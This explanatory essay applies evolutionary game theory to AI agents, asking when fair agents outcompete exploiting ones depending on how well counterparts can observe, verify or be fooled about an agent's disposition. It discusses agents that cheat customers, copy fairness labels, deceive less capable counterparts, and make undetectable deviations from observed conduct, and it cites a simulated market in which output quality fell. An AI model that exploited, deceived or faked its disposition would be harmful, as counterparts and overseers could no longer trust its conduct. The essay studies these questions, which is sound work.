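# How counterparts can observe the dispositions of AI agents, and which dispositions that favours

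## Why does it matter whether a counterpart can see an agent's disposition?

An AI agent is a software system, usually running on a large language model, that acts on someone's behalf, for example by serving customers, buying and selling, or negotiating terms. The person or firm it acts for is its principal, and the person, firm or other AI agent it deals with is its counterpart. Agents differ in disposition, meaning how they tend to act toward others. For example, an agent may tend to honour a deal after the counterpart has committed to it, or to take advantage of the counterpart. How common each disposition becomes depends on what developers intend, but also on which agents bring in money for the businesses that use them.

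Economists developed a theory of this kind of competition among people well before there were AI agents to apply it to. In this theory, called the indirect evolutionary approach, people's preferences determine how they behave. Their behaviour and others' responses to it determine their material payoff, which is the money, sales or other success they get from the interaction. Material payoffs then determine which preferences spread, and the process repeats with the changed population. The approach is "indirect" because selection affects behaviour only through preferences, whereas older evolutionary models programmed each player with an action.

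Visible dispositions offer an answer to a puzzle about human behaviour. In experiments, people turn down unfair offers even though refusing costs them money, and they honour a stranger's trust when they could have kept the gains, as Alger and Weibull (2018) describe in their survey *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation*. If material success decides which traits last, self-interested people should have displaced them long ago. In 1992, Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari proposed that economists ask which preferences would survive instead of taking preferences as given. In their two-player game, where each player knew the other's preferences, a taste for reciprocity survived. Güth (1995) examined retaliation in *An Evolutionary Approach to Explaining Cooperative Behavior by Reciprocal Incentives*. Retaliating doesn't undo the harm, but players with an incentive to do it came out ahead materially,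 because someone who can see that an attack will provoke retaliation has a reason not to attack.

This can happen without anyone aiming at material success. Güth and Kliemt (2004), in *The Evolution of Trust(worthiness) in the Net*, borrow an analogy from the economist Armen Alchian, who argued in 1950 that competition weeds out unprofitable firms whatever their managers are trying to do. Their own example is German and Japanese companies run by engineers, which put quality first when that looked like a financial mistake and turned out to have the more profitable strategy.

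### A customer, a fair agent and an exploiting agent

Suppose a customer meets an agent and can deal with it or walk away. If the customer walks away, each side gets a payoff of 1. If they deal and the agent honours the deal, each side gets 3. If the agent exploits the customer, the customer gets 0 and the agent gets 5. There are two types of agent, where a type is defined by the preferences or rule the agent acts on. The fair agent honours every deal and the exploiting agent honours none.

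*Trust in the Shadow of the Courts* (Brennan, Güth and Kliemt, 1997) analyses a game with the same structure, using notation that helps to separate preferences from payoffs. The trustworthy type has a "conscience parameter", m, which it subtracts from what it would gain by exploiting. In the numbers above, the exploiting agent compares 5 with 3 and cheats, while the fair agent compares 5 − m with 3 and honours the deal if m is greater than 2. But m affects only the agent's choice, not what it earns. A fair agent that honours a deal earns 3 and an exploiting agent that cheats earns 5, and these earnings determine which type spreads.

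Suppose customers can see an agent's type before they decide whether to deal with it. They deal with fair agents, because that gets them 3 rather than the 1 they get by walking away, and they walk away from exploiting agents, who would leave them with 0. Fair agents therefore earn 3 and exploiting agents earn 1. If each type's share in the next round is proportional to its present share times its earnings, fair agents that start at 10 per cent of the population make up 25 per cent after one round, then 50, 75 and 90. They take over however rare they are at the start, as long as there are some.

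When customers cannot see an agent's type, they know only what fraction of agents are fair, and dealing earns them 3 times that fraction on average. Walking away always earns them 1, so dealing is better only when more than a third of agents are fair. Above that threshold customers deal with everyone, and exploiting agents spread because they earn 5 while fair agents earn 3. If 60 per cent of agents are fair at the start, the same growth rule reduces their share to 47 per cent, then 35, then 24. At 24 per cent customers stop dealing altogether, so the spread of exploiting agents leaves every agent, fair or exploiting, earning 1.

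Below the threshold, the two types earn the same as long as customers never deal by mistake, so nothing pushes the share of fair agents further down. Brennan and colleagues point out that customers will make mistakes. If they deal by mistake in 2 per cent of encounters, a fair agent averages 1.04 and an exploiting agent 1.08. The gap is tiny, but it always favours exploiting agents, and over a long enough time it eliminates the fair type.

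So the same two types, with the same payoffs, have opposite outcomes depending only on what the customer can see. The exploiting agent has every option the fair agent has, plus one more. If nobody reacted to an agent's type, giving up an option could never benefit the agent. In line with this, Alger and Weibull report that pure self-interest survives when a player's success depends only on its own choice. A fair disposition can therefore gain only through the counterpart's response. Economists call this kind of restriction a commitment, a limit on one's own later choices that can change how others act if they see it. If the customer cannot see the commitment, the agent still forgoes 2 on each deal but gets no benefit in return.

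The result holds well beyond this one game. According to Alger and Weibull, pure material self-interest is unstable in virtually every game that theorists have looked at when players know one another's preferences, but it prevails when preferences are private and a large population meets at random. They add that other dispositions can also gain an advantage if players of the same kind meet more often than they would by chance. An agent that serves anyone on an open website gets little help from such matching, so the success of its other dispositions depends mostly on whether counterparts can see them.

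Both cases are extremes. In markets between them, customers may learn an agent's type only some of the time, or an exploiting agent may be able to imitate the signs of a fair one.

### When both sides can cheat

The customer in the example can lose but cannot cheat. In many dealings each side could take advantage of the other, and the standard model for these is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players choose at the same time, without a binding agreement, whether to cooperate or to defect. One player's material payoff looks like this, and the other's is the mirror image:

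| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3 | 0 |
| **Defect** | 5 | 1 |

Defecting gives a player a higher payoff whatever the other side does (5 rather than 3 if the other side cooperates, 1 rather than 0 if it defects). Two players who care only about their own payoff therefore both defect and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both cooperated. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (Ao and Wu, 2026) uses these values, which match the payoffs in the customer's game, to illustrate a model of people who choose which AI will act for them.

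Visibility still helps in a prisoner's dilemma, but it now carries a risk. A counterpart that recognises an agent as one that always cooperates can defect, take 5 and leave it with 0. A fair agent in the customer's game doesn't face this risk, since the worst a customer can do is leave. In a prisoner's dilemma, a safer visible type cooperates with its own kind and defects against everyone else. Alger and Weibull work through such a case. With the payoffs in the table, suppose a tenth of the population is of that type and the rest are purely self-interested. Self-interested players earn 1 in every meeting. The conditional type earns 1 against them and 3 against its own kind, or 1.2 on average, so it spreads. For this to happen, its members must be able to tell which type they are facing, and they must settle on cooperating with each other, because mutual defection would also be a stable outcome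 between them.

### What types and spread mean for AI agents

An AI agent's type is a model plus its instructions, whereas a person's type is a set of preferences. A developer trains the model, and an operator, a business that deploys the model in its own product, usually adds a system prompt. These are instructions that the model receives before a conversation starts, and the people who talk to it often cannot read them. In *Project Vend*, for example, the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a small shop in its office for about a month, and used a system prompt to give Claude the role of owner. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) notes that commercial developers also let firms alter a model's behaviour by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on their own data.

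The evidence conflicts on how much of an agent's disposition comes from its instructions. In a simulated buying and selling game, *How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?* (2025) found that the same underlying model reached quite different prices depending on its assigned persona. Sellers with a competitive or cunning persona did very well against altruistic or cooperative buyers, and prices fell when the personas were reversed.

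Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested bargaining with real goods and got a different result. Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell and how they wanted their agent to bargain, and the company turned each interview into a system prompt. The agents then traded without human involvement, making 186 deals worth a little over $4,000 in the market that counted. Some employees had asked for friendliness and others for hard bargaining, but the aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on prices once the analysis allowed for the higher asking prices that aggressive sellers had named in their interviews. The choice of model did affect prices. In parallel runs that mixed two models, the stronger one sold the same broken folding bike for $65 and the weaker one for $38. Across items that sold more than once, the stronger model got $2.68 more as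 a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, compared with a median price of $12.

A market where employees trade ping-pong balls with their colleagues is a weak test of aggression, and Anthropic says it did not make the market especially competitive. Either the model or its instructions can probably matter more, depending on the setting, so a counterpart that knows only one of them may still not know the agent's disposition. The employees noticed little difference between the models. On a seven-point scale with 4 as the fair midpoint, they rated deals by the stronger model at 4.05 and deals by the weaker one at 4.06.

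AI agents do not reproduce, so a type of agent spreads when operators and users deploy it more, or copy its instructions, and drop the alternatives. In Ao and Wu's model, an AI becomes more or less common through adoption by its users, while the preferences of the humans who choose it evolve in the usual sense. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) likens one cycle of improving a model or agent to a generation, the modified versions to offspring, and the choice among them to natural selection.

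In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) ran small simulated markets, each with twenty agents that answered arithmetic problems for 25 rounds. The agents all used the same model and differed only in their system prompts. An agent earned 100 units per answer, and when its balance fell below zero the experimenters replaced it with a new agent, whose prompt was a reworded copy of one from the five most profitable survivors. In one market a wrong answer cost 500 units, and average accuracy rose from 37 to 94 per cent. In the other, wrong answers cost nothing, but each token (a short fragment of text) an agent produced cost 1 unit. Accuracy there fell from 37 to 10 per cent, and prompts with lines such as "Silence is mandatory" took over. The agents never learned the payment rule. Rewording alone does not explain the fall, because accuracy did not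 drop in a control condition where the experimenters removed agents at random.

The experiment covers only part of the loop, because nobody in it could inspect an agent and then decline to deal with it. But in the market that collapsed, right and wrong answers earned the same payment, much as they would from a customer who could not tell them apart, and the type of agent that delivered less took over.

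Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, has argued that natural selection will give AI systems drives for self-preservation and dominance. Boudry and Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine* that selection processes can be more or less Darwinian, and that the argument is not compelling as it stands. They may well be right about drives, but the evolutionary argument about the customer's game requires only that agents which earn more get more use, whether through blind competition or deliberate choice. Berninghaus, Güth and Kliemt checked whether that difference matters in *From Teleology to Evolution*. They solved several versions of a trust game, ranging from one in which players pick their own type with full foresight to one in which nobody chooses anything, and the results were very similar. Even with foresight, when types were private and information about them cost money, the only outcome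 in which all players made the same choice was the one where nobody was trustworthy. An operator who writes a system prompt to increase revenue is in much the same position as the players who pick their type with foresight.

The counterpart may be a customer in a shop like the one Claude ran, a negotiator for the opposing party, or another agent, as in every trade between the employees' agents. Before it commits, it can learn an agent's type from the developer's published specification of how its models should behave, from disclosure of the model and its system prompt, from reviews and reputation, and by probing the agent with questions, offers or small transactions.

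## How much must be visible for a non-selfish disposition to survive?

In the customer's game, fair agents take over when customers always see an agent's type and lose out when customers never do. Real customers are usually somewhere in between, and may have heard about one agent from a friend but know nothing about the next. Economists describe this using observability, p, the probability that a counterpart learns a player's type before acting. *Evolution of Preferences* (Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya, 2007) works out which outcomes can last when p is 1, 0, or close to either.

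### How the model works

The model starts with a very large population whose members are paired at random to play a game in which both players have the same options and payoffs, such as the prisoner's dilemma above. Each player's type describes its preferences, and the model allows any preferences. A player may care only about its own payoff, care about the other player's too, or prefer one action whatever happens. Earlier work often compared a few hand-picked types, so the winner might have lost to a type the modeller left out.

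Before acting, each player sees the other's type with probability p. Otherwise it knows only how common each type is. Sometimes only one player sees the other's type, and neither knows whether the other has seen its own. Each player chooses the action that best serves its own preferences, given what it expects the other to do. Material payoffs then determine which types become more common.

An outcome is stable if it survives the arrival of a few newcomers of any type. The established types must earn at least as much as the newcomers, and behaviour across the population must hardly change while the newcomers are rare. Newcomers that earn the same may stay.

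Dekel and colleagues call a strategy efficient if no other strategy would earn more when both players adopt it. In the prisoner's dilemma cooperation is efficient, because two cooperators get 3 each and two defectors get 1. The comparison leaves out the outcome in which one player gets 5 and the other gets 0, because those players act differently. Dekel and colleagues also use the Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices from which neither player could gain by changing only its own choice. Mutual defection is a strict Nash equilibrium, meaning that a player who switched alone would do worse, getting 0 instead of 1. Both definitions use material payoffs, whatever the players themselves want.

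If players always see each other's types, only efficient outcomes can be stable. If they never see them, only Nash equilibria can be stable, and every strict Nash equilibrium is stable.

The efficiency result depends on what economists call the secret handshake. Newcomers defect against the established players but cooperate with one another, as the conditional type did in the earlier prisoner's dilemma, and so they spread. This is impossible without observability, because nobody can respond to a type they cannot see. A newcomer can then gain only by taking whichever action has the highest payoff against the current population, which destabilises any outcome that is not a Nash equilibrium.

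### A little observability

Both requirements still hold when p is slightly below 1 or slightly above 0, at least for pure outcomes, in which nobody randomises. But an inefficient strict equilibrium that is stable at p = 0 can become unstable at any p above 0, however small.

*Evolution of Preferences in Multiple Populations* (Tu and Juang, 2018) shows how this happens in a prisoner's dilemma. A newcomer cooperates when it recognises another newcomer and defects otherwise. With the payoffs used above and p = 0.1, two newcomers recognise each other in 1 per cent of their meetings and get 3 each. In 18 per cent, only one recognises the other, so it cooperates and gets 0 while the other defects and gets 5. In the remaining 81 per cent, both defect and get 1. A newcomer therefore averages 1.29 with its own kind and 1 with everyone else, while the established players always get 1.

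The newcomers in this construction are indifferent to how the game ends, so they may cooperate even with a partner who will probably defect. A business is unlikely to design such an agent on purpose. But stability requires that no possible type can get in, so it fails because these newcomers can.

Mutual cooperation cannot replace defection when p is that low, since it is not a Nash equilibrium. So in the prisoner's dilemma with slight observability, no pure outcome is stable. Full observability does not guarantee a stable outcome either. Tu and Juang describe a game in which two players get 10 each if both yield and nothing if both press. If only one yields, they get unequal amounts that add up to more than 20. The efficient strategy is to yield at random with a certain probability, but it is unstable by the standard of Dekel and colleagues, so the game has no stable outcome. In such cases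 the theory does not predict how the population will change, so it does not imply that selfish types, or any others, will prevail.

"Slight observability" here means that players rarely see a type, but what they see is always correct. Pardo (2017), in *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"*, considers signals that may be wrong, and finds that if a signal is almost uninformative, all strict equilibria remain stable however often players receive it. A customer who learns the truth about one agent in ten is therefore in a different position from one who gets a barely informative signal about every agent.

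### The customer's game with partial observability

Between the extremes in the customer's game, customers who see an agent's type act on it and the rest use the one-third threshold, at least when there are only two types.

If more than a third of agents are fair, customers deal with any agent they don't recognise as exploiting, so fair agents earn 3 every time. An exploiting agent earns 1 when the customer sees its type, which happens with probability p, and 5 otherwise. Its average is p × 1 + (1 − p) × 5, or 5 − 4p, so fair agents earn more only if p exceeds 1/2.

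Suppose fewer than a third of agents are fair, so that customers without information walk away. Exploiting agents earn 1 from every customer. Fair agents earn 3 from the share p of customers who recognise them and 1 from the rest, an average of 1 + 2p, so they spread whenever p is above zero. Customers' occasional mistakes, which eliminated the fair type when p was 0, barely change this. If uninformed customers deal by mistake 2 per cent of the time, a p of about 2 per cent is enough to offset the exploiting agents' advantage from those mistakes.

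So if p is above 1/2, fair agents take over from any starting point. If p is between 0 and 1/2, fair agents lose ground above one third and gain it below, and the population settles there. With p = 0.2 and the growth rule used earlier, a population that starts at 60 per cent fair goes to 52, 43, 35 and 28 per cent, and then back up to 35. The swings around one third come from having every uninformed customer switch at once. If customers adjust gradually, some of them deal and some do not, in just the proportion that makes the two types equally profitable:

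| p | Share of fair agents in the long run | Uninformed customers who deal | Average earnings of an agent | Average earnings of a customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0.2** | one third | 25% | 1.80 | 1.13 |
| **0.4** | one third | 67% | 2.60 | 1.27 |
| **0.6** | all | 100% | 3.00 | 3.00 |

Doubling p from 0.2 to 0.4 does not increase the number of fair agents. It makes uninformed customers more willing to deal, and agents of both types get most of the benefit. Customers gain little until p passes 1/2, when their average earnings jump from 1.33 to 3 because the exploiting agents disappear. Someone who measured the effect of a modest disclosure rule in a market like this could therefore find more trade but no improvement in honesty, and wrongly conclude that disclosure does not work.

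The threshold of 1/2 comes from the payoffs. An agent that cheats gains 2 if it goes unseen (5 instead of 3), and gets 4 less if it is seen (1 instead of 5), so p has to exceed 2/4. If unseen cheating yielded 9, p would have to exceed 3/4, and if it yielded only 4, p would have to exceed 1/3. Agents that handle large sums in one-off deals therefore need more visibility to stay honest than agents that make small sales, such as snacks.

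If customers all refused to deal with any agent whose type they had not seen, fair agents would take over at any p above zero, however small. But once more than a third of agents are fair, each uninformed customer does better by dealing, so the rule would be hard to keep up.

### Can a disposition survive unseen?

Papers on this subject often conclude that non-selfish preferences survive only if others can see them. *On the Evolution of Preferences* (Gamba, 2011) describes two studies from 2001 that support this. Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya showed that when nobody can see preferences, a stable population must play a Nash equilibrium of the material game. Efe Ok and Fernando Vega-Redondo concluded that evolution then favours players who pursue their own material payoff. This is because, if players have correct beliefs about how others behave and nobody can respond to a hidden type, a player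 who maximises its own payoff does at least as well as any other type.

The argument assumes that players meet at random. *Homo Moralis* (Alger and Weibull, 2012) keeps preferences private but lets matching be assortative, so players meet their own type more often than they would by chance. Its index of assortativity is the probability that a player of a given type meets that type, minus the probability that a player of another type meets it, in the limit as one of the two types becomes very rare. The index is 0 when matching is random and 1 when each type meets only itself.

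They find that evolution favours a type they call *homo moralis*. If w(x, y) is the material payoff from playing x against y, this type maximises

(1 − κ) · w(x, y) + κ · w(x, x)

where κ, the degree of morality, lies between 0 and 1. The left-hand part is ordinary self-interest. The right-hand part is what the player would get if the other side did the same as it does, so a player with κ = 1 asks what would happen if everyone acted that way. The stable degree of morality equals the index of assortativity.

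The result follows from what a rare newcomer would earn. If the index is σ, a newcomer that plays x meets its own kind with probability σ and otherwise meets an established player, who plays y. Its average payoff is (1 − σ) · w(x, y) + σ · w(x, x). An established population of *homo moralis* with κ = σ already maximises this payoff, so a newcomer can earn as much as the established players but no more.

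In the prisoner's dilemma used above, Alger and Weibull's formula gives no cooperation until the index reaches 1/4. At 1/2, players cooperate two thirds of the time, and from 2/3 upwards they always cooperate. A little assortment may therefore change players' preferences without changing their behaviour.

A large market share can make AI agents' assortment look higher than it is. If a model holds 60 per cent of a market and encounters are random, its agents meet other copies of it in 60 per cent of their encounters, but agents running rival models also meet copies of it in 60 per cent of theirs, so the index of assortativity is 0. Agents that trade mostly within one company's network would have a positive index, whether or not anyone outside could see how they behave.

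In many markets, players choose their partners rather than being matched at random. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023) models this, starting from the case where preferences are visible, and finds that neither selfish preferences nor preferences for the highest joint payoff necessarily prevail. The efficiency result for full observability therefore also depends on random matching.

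Gamba instead drops the assumption that players' beliefs about one another are correct. Her example is a short centipede game, in which two players take turns to stop or continue while the total payoff grows. If the first player stops at once, she gets 1 and the second player gets 0. If the second player stops next, the first gets 0 and the second gets 2. If the second player continues, the first makes the last choice. Stopping then gives her 3 and the second player 1, while continuing gives her 2 and the second player 4. Altruists, who want the highest joint payoff, always continue. Selfish players expect others to be selfish too, so they stop as soon as they can.

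Because they stop, they never find out what would have happened if they had continued. Their pessimism may be very wrong in a population full of altruists, but nothing they observe contradicts it. Game theorists call this a self-confirming equilibrium. If q is the share of altruists, and players take each role half the time, an altruist earns 3q on average and a selfish player earns q + 1/2. Altruists earn more once they make up over a quarter of the population, and from then on they take over, even though nobody can see who is an altruist.

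The selfish players lose because they are badly informed. A selfish player who knew that the population was full of altruists would continue as the first mover, stop at the last turn and collect 3. Gamba acknowledges that selfish newcomers with more optimistic beliefs would outperform the altruists and spread until altruists fell to about a third of the population. She argues that occasional experiments may not be enough to correct a pessimist, who can dismiss a surprising result as someone's mistake. That is plausible for a person who plays occasionally, but less so for a business that runs an agent through thousands of transactions and can compare the results of two sets of instructions. This exception therefore probably protects non-selfish AI agents less than it protects non-selfish people.

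### When the two sides come from different populations

In the model of Dekel and colleagues, both players come from the same population. This fits two AI agents trading with each other reasonably well, but it fits a human customer and an AI agent badly, because customers don't turn into agents and the two sides have different options. Tu and Juang give each side its own population, actions and payoffs, and let new types appear on either side or on both at once.

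When preferences are unseen, the results stay the same. When they are fully observable, a stable outcome now has to be Pareto efficient, meaning that neither side could do better without the other doing worse. Many outcomes can meet this condition. In the customer's game, honouring the deal meets it, with 3 for each side, but so does exploiting the customer, which gives the customer 0 and the agent 5. Visibility alone therefore no longer determines how the two sides divide the gains. In this game, the customer's freedom to leave rules out the 0–5 division, because leaving gives the customer 1.

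Tu and Juang's closest parallel to the customer's game comes from Richard Dawkins, who used it in 1976 to describe conflict between parents. A male can be faithful or desert, and a female can be coy or fast. A faithful male and his partner get 5 each if she is fast and 2 each if she is coy. A male who deserts gets 15 from a fast female, who is left with −5, and nothing from a coy one. This game has no stable outcome if evolution acts directly on behaviour, but if it acts on visible preferences, faithful males and fast females can be stable, provided that females are fast only with a male who is certain to stay. A deserting type then gives up 5 with almost every partner to get 15 from an occasional gullible one, so it does worse than the faithful type as long as gullible newcomers make up less than three sixteenths of the females.

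The same calculation for the customer's game gives a limit of one half. If agents' types are visible but half the customers ignore them, exploiting agents get 5 from those customers and 1 from the rest, for an average of 3, which is also what fair agents earn. A customer who ignores an agent's type has the same effect on the agent's payoff as one who can't see it, so p depends on customers' attention as well as on what developers and operators disclose.

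Near-perfect observability is also less reliable at eliminating worse outcomes when the two sides come from separate populations. In one of Tu and Juang's examples, the two sides can coordinate on an outcome worth 5 to each, or on a better one worth 5 to one side and 10 to the other. The worse outcome is unstable when observability is perfect (p = 1), but it can be stable at any lower p, even 0.999. The side that gets 5 either way gains nothing from the change and loses whenever a newcomer tries the better option with a partner who does not go along. Similarly, an improvement in how agents treat customers may fail to spread if it brings the agents' operators nothing. Moving from no deal to an honoured deal avoids this problem because both sides' payoffs rise from 1 to 3.

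In a prisoner's dilemma between two populations, mutual defection is still unstable at any p above zero, but the handshake needs newcomers in both populations. A developer can release a new kind of agent quickly, but the agent will have no partners for the handshake until some of its counterparts change too. In the customer's game, fair agents don't need their counterparts to change, because self-interested customers already prefer them when they can tell them apart from other agents.

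## What happens when a disposition can be faked?

The calculations so far assume that customers who learn an agent's type learn it correctly. An exploiting agent has good reason to hide its type, because it earns 5 from a customer who thinks it is fair and only 1 from a customer who doesn't.

Economists first encountered this problem when studying human honesty. Frank (1987) asked in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function* whether a self-interested person would choose to have a conscience. A blush can expose a lie, which is embarrassing at the time, but being known to blush is a great advantage where trust matters. In Frank's model, a conscience works as a commitment, for example to keep a promise even after breaking it has become profitable. It therefore helps its owner only if others can detect it, as with the fair agent's disposition.

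If blushing wins trust, though, people can benefit from blushing even if they have no conscience. Arthur Robson and Larry Samuelson made this objection in 2011, in a passage quoted in *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences* (Heller and Mohlin, 2019). Robson and Samuelson argue that evolution also shapes the signs that are usually said to reveal people's preferences, such as a tightening of the lips, and the connection between those signs and the feelings behind them. "We cannot simply assume that mimicry is impossible", they write, since animals mimic one another and some people get by through misleading others.

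Secret handshakes are also open to mimicry in some games. *Efficiency in evolutionary games* (Robson, 1990) considers games with several stable outcomes, some better than others, and newcomers who carry a signal that doesn't lower their payoff. The newcomers use the signal to recognise one another and move to a better outcome, so they can displace any inferior one. A mimic gains nothing here, because the better outcome is also stable and anyone who departs from it does worse. In a prisoner's dilemma, however, a player who gives the signal and then defects gets 5 from each of the newcomers, who get only 3 from each other. Mimics spread until the signal no longer identifies cooperators, and everyone goes back to defecting until a new signal appears. Heller and Mohlin cite a 2001 analysis of such cycles by Thomas Wiseman and Okan Yilankaya.

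### A label that exploiting agents can copy

Suppose every fair agent in the customer's game carries a label, which an exploiting agent can copy at a cost of k per encounter. Customers cannot tell a copy from the original, and they deal only with labelled agents. A fair agent earns 3, an exploiting agent without the label earns 1, and an exploiting agent with the label earns 5 − k.

An exploiting agent gains by copying the label as long as k is below 4, because it then earns 5 − k, which is more than the 1 it earns without the label. But exploiting agents with fake labels earn more than fair agents only if k is below 2. If k is 3, for example, every exploiting agent does better with a fake label, and customers who trust the label sometimes get cheated. The exploiting type still dies out, because its members earn 2 while fair agents earn 3. Finding fake labels in a market therefore doesn't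 show that the label has failed.

If k is below 2, labelled exploiters spread until the share of fair agents among labelled ones falls to the one-third threshold. If customers adjust gradually, the market settles where a share k/2 of them deal. With k = 1, half of them deal, and a fair agent averages 2, as does an exploiting agent after paying for its label. Customers average 1, the same as if there were no label and they never dealt, so the agents get all the benefit of the trade that the label creates.

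These results assume that the label costs fair agents nothing. If it costs both types the same amount, k, an exploiting agent earns 5 − k and a fair one earns 3 − k, so the exploiter still earns 2 more however expensive the label is. An expensive certificate is therefore not evidence of fairness if anyone can buy it. The label works only if it costs an exploiting agent at least 2 more than it costs a fair one. A large enough penalty for a false specification might achieve this, since a fair agent would never have to pay it.

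### When customers can check

Customers may also be able to check whether a label is accurate. *Strategic dynamics of social mimicry* (Fearon, 2013) studies people who pretend to belong to a group to get some benefit. The number of pretenders and the effort others put into detecting them depend on each other.

In the customer's game, suppose that copying the label is free and that a customer can pay 0.1 to learn an agent's true type before dealing. A customer who discovers a fake refuses to deal and gets 1 instead of 0, so checking is worthwhile only if more than 10 per cent of labelled agents are fakes. Below that level nobody checks, so fakes earn 5 and their share grows. If their share rises above 10 per cent, everybody checks, which cuts a fake's earnings to 1 and makes the share shrink. The two sides balance when 10 per cent of labelled agents are fakes and half the customers check,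 because a fake then earns an average of 3, the same as a fair agent.

Raising the cost of copying does not reduce the number of fakes in this balance unless that cost reaches 2. If k rises from 0 to 1, the share of customers who check falls to a quarter, and 10 per cent of labelled agents are still fakes. Lowering the cost of a check from 0.1 to 0.05 reduces the share of fakes to 5 per cent.

*Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner's Dilemma Games* reports an argument from Frank's later work that people invest more in scrutiny when meeting cheats would do them more harm. If being cheated left the customer with −9 instead of 0, a check that exposed a fake would save 10, and fakes would settle at 1 per cent. The same paper describes how scrutiny and manipulation could reach a standoff in which each side invests more just to keep its position, though one side may also pull ahead.

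### When deception and preferences evolve together

In the label example, copying and checking always work, and each lowers a player's payoff by a fixed amount. Heller and Mohlin let the ability to deceive evolve along with preferences. In their model, a type combines preferences with a level of cleverness, numbered from 1 upwards. Level 1 doesn't lower a player's payoff, and each higher level lowers it more. Players meet at random, and when their levels differ, the cleverer one deceives the other with some probability.

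A successful deceiver sees the victim's preferences and can make the victim believe anything about what the deceiver will do, and the victim responds to that false belief. If the deception fails, or the players are equally clever, each sees the other's true preferences and they play a Nash equilibrium given those preferences. Types spread according to their material payoff minus a penalty for their cleverness.

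Heller and Mohlin's first main result is that only efficient outcomes, meaning those with the highest possible total payoff for the two players, can be stable, except in games with special coincidences among the payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma used here, the efficient outcome is mutual cooperation, with a total of 6. The result holds even when deception takes little effort and always works against less clever players, because equally clever players still see each other accurately and can use a secret handshake.

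An efficient outcome may still be unstable. Heller and Mohlin divide the cost of each level by the probability that a player at that level deceives someone at level 1, and call the lowest of these ratios the effective cost of deception. The efficient outcome is stable if no player can gain more than this cost by departing from it, and unstable otherwise. They prove this for games with a punishment, an action that keeps the other player below the efficient payoff whatever that player does. In the prisoner's dilemma, defection is a punishment because it leaves the other player with at most 1.

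A player who defects on a cooperator gains 2 (5 instead of 3). Suppose that being at level 2 reduces a player's payoff by 0.5 and lets them deceive a level-1 player 20 per cent of the time, and that no higher level has a lower effective cost of deception. The effective cost is then 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5, which exceeds the gain of 2, so cooperation is stable. A deceiver would average 3 + 0.2 × 2 − 0.5 = 2.9, less than the 3 that everyone else gets. If level 2 deceives 40 per cent of the time, the effective cost falls to 1.25 and a deceiver averages 3.3, so neither cooperation nor anything else is stable. Heller and Mohlin suggest that such a population may cycle endlessly between trusting cooperation and periods when clever and naive players coexist and behave less efficiently.

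The critical value of 2 is the same as in the label example, where a copied label fools every customer and the effective cost of deception is k. The two cases differ when deception can fail. The exploiting agent in the customer's game cheats everyone who deals with it, so it earns only 1 from a customer who sees through it. If a fake label fools half the customers, this agent averages 3 before paying for the label, and any cost puts it behind fair agents. A deceiver in Heller and Mohlin's model can tell when its deception has failed and cooperate instead, which makes it much harder to eliminate. If the exploiting agent could likewise cheat only the customers it had fooled and honour its deals with the rest, it would average 4, and the label would have to cost more than 1 to drive it out.

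When cooperation is stable in this model, everyone is at level 1 and nobody deceives anyone. In other games, deceivers and their victims can coexist, with both much worse off. In one of Heller and Mohlin's examples, players play rock-paper-scissors for 1 a win and −1 a loss. Being at level 2 lowers a player's payoff by 1 but always fools level 1 players. A population can be stable with 90 per cent of its members at level 2, and everyone earns −0.9. Level 2 players mostly meet one another, when their advantage is useless, and level 1 players lose nearly every game. If everyone were at level 1, they would all average 0.

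The favourable result for cooperation also depends on players seeing each other's type accurately whenever deception fails. Heller and Mohlin relaxed this assumption by letting an undeceived player see the other's type only with probability p. For any p between 0 and 1, mutual cooperation is then unstable in the prisoner's dilemma, where each side is tempted to cheat, however much effort deception takes, and the game has no stable outcome. In games where an efficient outcome is also a Nash equilibrium, that outcome remains stable at every p.

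### Programs that read each other's code

An agent could not fake its disposition if its counterpart could read the program that was going to act. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz proposed a model of this, in which each player submits a program that receives the other program's source code before acting. In this model, a program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs.

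*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) starts from Tennenholtz's example, a program called CliqueBot. It cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two copies cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma and get 3 each. A player who switches to any other program faces defection and gets at most 1, so neither player has a reason to switch. But CliqueBot also defects against a perfectly cooperative program whose code is slightly different.

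In 2022, Andrew Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell studied a more flexible program called DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". It searches for a mathematical proof, up to a certain length, that the other program will cooperate with it, and defects if it doesn't find one. No program can exploit it, because its proof system proves only true statements, so whenever DupocBot cooperates, the other program does too.

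Two copies of DupocBot cooperate with each other if the permitted proof length is large enough. Each copy cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. This condition seems circular, but a result in logic called Löb's theorem shows that it can be met. If there were a short enough proof of the statement "DupocBot cooperates with its copy", DupocBot would find it and cooperate, making the statement true. The proof system can verify that reasoning, so it can prove that the statement is true if it is provable. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove this about a statement can also prove the statement itself, so both copies find the proof they need.

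A more trusting program, CupodBot, does worse. It cooperates unless it can prove that the other program will defect. Duclaux and colleagues settled an open question with a computer-checked proof that CupodBot cooperates and DupocBot defects when the two meet. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns each program into the other and any proof into another proof of the same length, so the two must act in opposite ways. Since no program can exploit DupocBot, it must be the one that defects. DupocBot was designed only to avoid being exploited, but it exploits CupodBot. With the payoffs used here, DupocBot gets 5 and CupodBot gets 0.

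All of this concerns small programs whose behaviour can be proved. Duclaux and colleagues acknowledge that much work remains before the theory applies to large neural networks such as language models.

### When an agent can change its conduct unseen

Most counterparts see less than the full code, so Duclaux and colleagues also study programs that receive only partial information about each other. Their central condition is that a player has "undetectable deviations" if, whatever program it starts with and whatever it observes about the other side, it can switch to a program that takes any action the player chooses and still looks the same to the other side.

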